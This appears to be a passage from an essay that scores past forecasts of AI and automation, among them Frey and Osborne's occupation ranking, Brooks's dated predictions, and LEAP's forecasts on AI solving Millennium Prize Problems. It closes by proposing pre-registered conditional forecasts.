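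METR's newer results don't fill this gap. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It also reports that AI agents score much lower when METR judges the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. The verification argument would predict this if training mostly improves the qualities that a program can score. But a broader standard is harder to meet anyway, so the lower scores alone don't prove the argument.

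### Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published a ranking of US occupations by how easily computers could take them over. According to Epoch AI's review of such rankings, AI researchers first judged whether computers could fully take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then extended these judgements to about 700 occupations, using nine features related to perception and handling objects, creativity, and social skills. They concluded that about half of US employment was at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70 per cent.

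In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne gave software developers a 4.2 per cent chance of automation, mathematicians 4.7 per cent and restaurant cooks 96 per cent. They suggested only that automation might happen within a decade or two, so nobody can give their probabilities a proper Brier score, but we can still compare their order with what has happened. AI agents have since learned to write complex software, while people still cook in restaurants. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that people have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September 2026.

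This doesn't prove Frey and Osborne wrong, because they forecast the automation of whole jobs, and AI hasn't fully taken over any of these three. But their ranking was a poor guide to which of the three AI would help with first. It did better on routine office work. They gave data entry keyers a 99 per cent chance of being automated, and those workers also rank at the top of Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's much newer index.

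The estimates depend heavily on whether researchers rate jobs or tasks. A 2016 study rated tasks and put only 9 per cent of employment across OECD countries, most of them wealthy, at high risk of automation. Epoch AI found very little agreement between rankings, though rankings designed for AI tend to place managers and professionals higher than older rankings do. Some methods have passed partial tests, with scores for older software and robots that match later changes in hiring and wages. But with so many conflicting rankings, one may match future events by chance.

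### Brooks's predictions since 2018

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates for cars, robots and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year since. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up well, but that he had been slightly too optimistic about technology overall. For example, he had predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5 per cent.

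Many of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can fail only if something happens before that year. A forecaster could keep an excellent record for decades by writing "no earlier than 2090" for every new technology. Brooks also gives no probabilities. If he was 90 per cent sure of each date, about one in ten should fail, and a perfect record over many predictions would suggest he had been too cautious.

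Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, judged seven of his predictions before their dates had arrived, leaving 19 open. Two of the seven were about robots. He had predicted that before 2028 nobody would deploy a robot that could physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or one that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. He counted both as correct 18 months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either.

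Early judgements like this are risky when progress can be sudden. In August 2026, after Claude had made progress on a related problem, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved, but it was proved three months later. Brooks's judgement is safer because a company would still have to manufacture, test and deploy a robot after the first good demonstration.

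Brooks's taxi predictions show how much a definition can matter. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo offered something that looked and felt like this in San Francisco eight years early. He didn't count the prediction as failed, because people help the cars remotely and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. But he later allowed remote help when he judged his prediction about fifty cities. Under that looser definition, the fifty-city prediction would still look correct, but the 2032 one would arguably have failed.

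### LEAP and the Riemann hypothesis

LEAP's forecasts are easier to score than Brooks's because they include probabilities and detailed rules. In August and September 2025, its panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median estimate for 2030 was 20.4 per cent among experts and 20.5 per cent among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

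AI helped to solve two of the Millennium Prize Problems within about a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude.

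The Lean and Mathlib communities, which work on the Lean language and its main mathematical library, certified the proof the next day. In a joint statement reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that the code runs without errors and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Alpöge had worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), so checking the proof took far less time than finding it.

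Even so, nobody can score LEAP's question yet. Under its rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof published in early 2027 could qualify in early 2029, but the only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, was recognised seven years after publication. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and that its president has said the prize rules date from before AI.

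Under LEAP's standard for "substantially assist", five expert mathematicians would have to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to exist without AI. Whether AI met this standard could be disputed for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. The question could also be answered "yes" on the basis of the Navier–Stokes result.

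The delay could completely change the scores. The table includes the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who works on LEAP and gave a 40 per cent chance.

| Forecast for 2030 | Brier score if the answer is "yes" | Brier score if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the Clay Mathematics Institute waits until 2031, the experts will get an excellent score even though AI made the breakthrough in 2026. Mayland suggests the institute's rules may be one reason the experts' probabilities were so low. The forecasts therefore don't show exactly how much the experts underestimated AI's mathematical ability.

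Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter, requiring an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof wouldn't qualify even after publication, because Alpöge directed Claude's work.

Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's other questions have clearer results. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

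The public's forecast on LEAP for the length of software tasks was also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of three hours by the end of 2026, and METR's result for the Mythos preview passed that 18 days after the survey opened.

These forecasts all underestimated progress in mathematics, software or other work with standard tests, so we can't tell from them whether people are equally cautious about robots or medicine. They also aren't independent, because progress in the same general models can improve results on many benchmarks at once. Hundreds of new proofs from a few models are strong evidence about mathematics, but they aren't hundreds of separate tests of the verification argument.

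### Avoiding explanations invented afterwards

Supporters of all three views can explain AI's success in mathematics now that it has happened. The eight cases in the table are also weak evidence, because most of their outcomes were known before anyone chose or rated them. Different cases could favour a different view.

To avoid this, supporters of each view could publish their forecasts before the outcome is known. Each forecast would need to include the event, the level of use, the date, a probability and the name of the person who will judge the result. A good place to start would be Brooks's prediction that no robot able to get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, will be on sale before 2030, even at a high price.

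Conditional forecasts would test the explanations more directly. A supporter of the data-supply view might give such a robot a 50 per cent chance of being on sale by 2032 if companies release a large collection of touch recordings by 2028, and a 15 per cent chance if they don't. Someone who thinks regulation is the main obstacle might say 30 per cent in both cases, but give very different probabilities depending on whether the safety rules change. Each condition will either be met or not, so a single robot would test only one forecast from each pair and wouldn't settle the argument. The forecasters would need to do the same for many products, including some that they expect to count against their own view.
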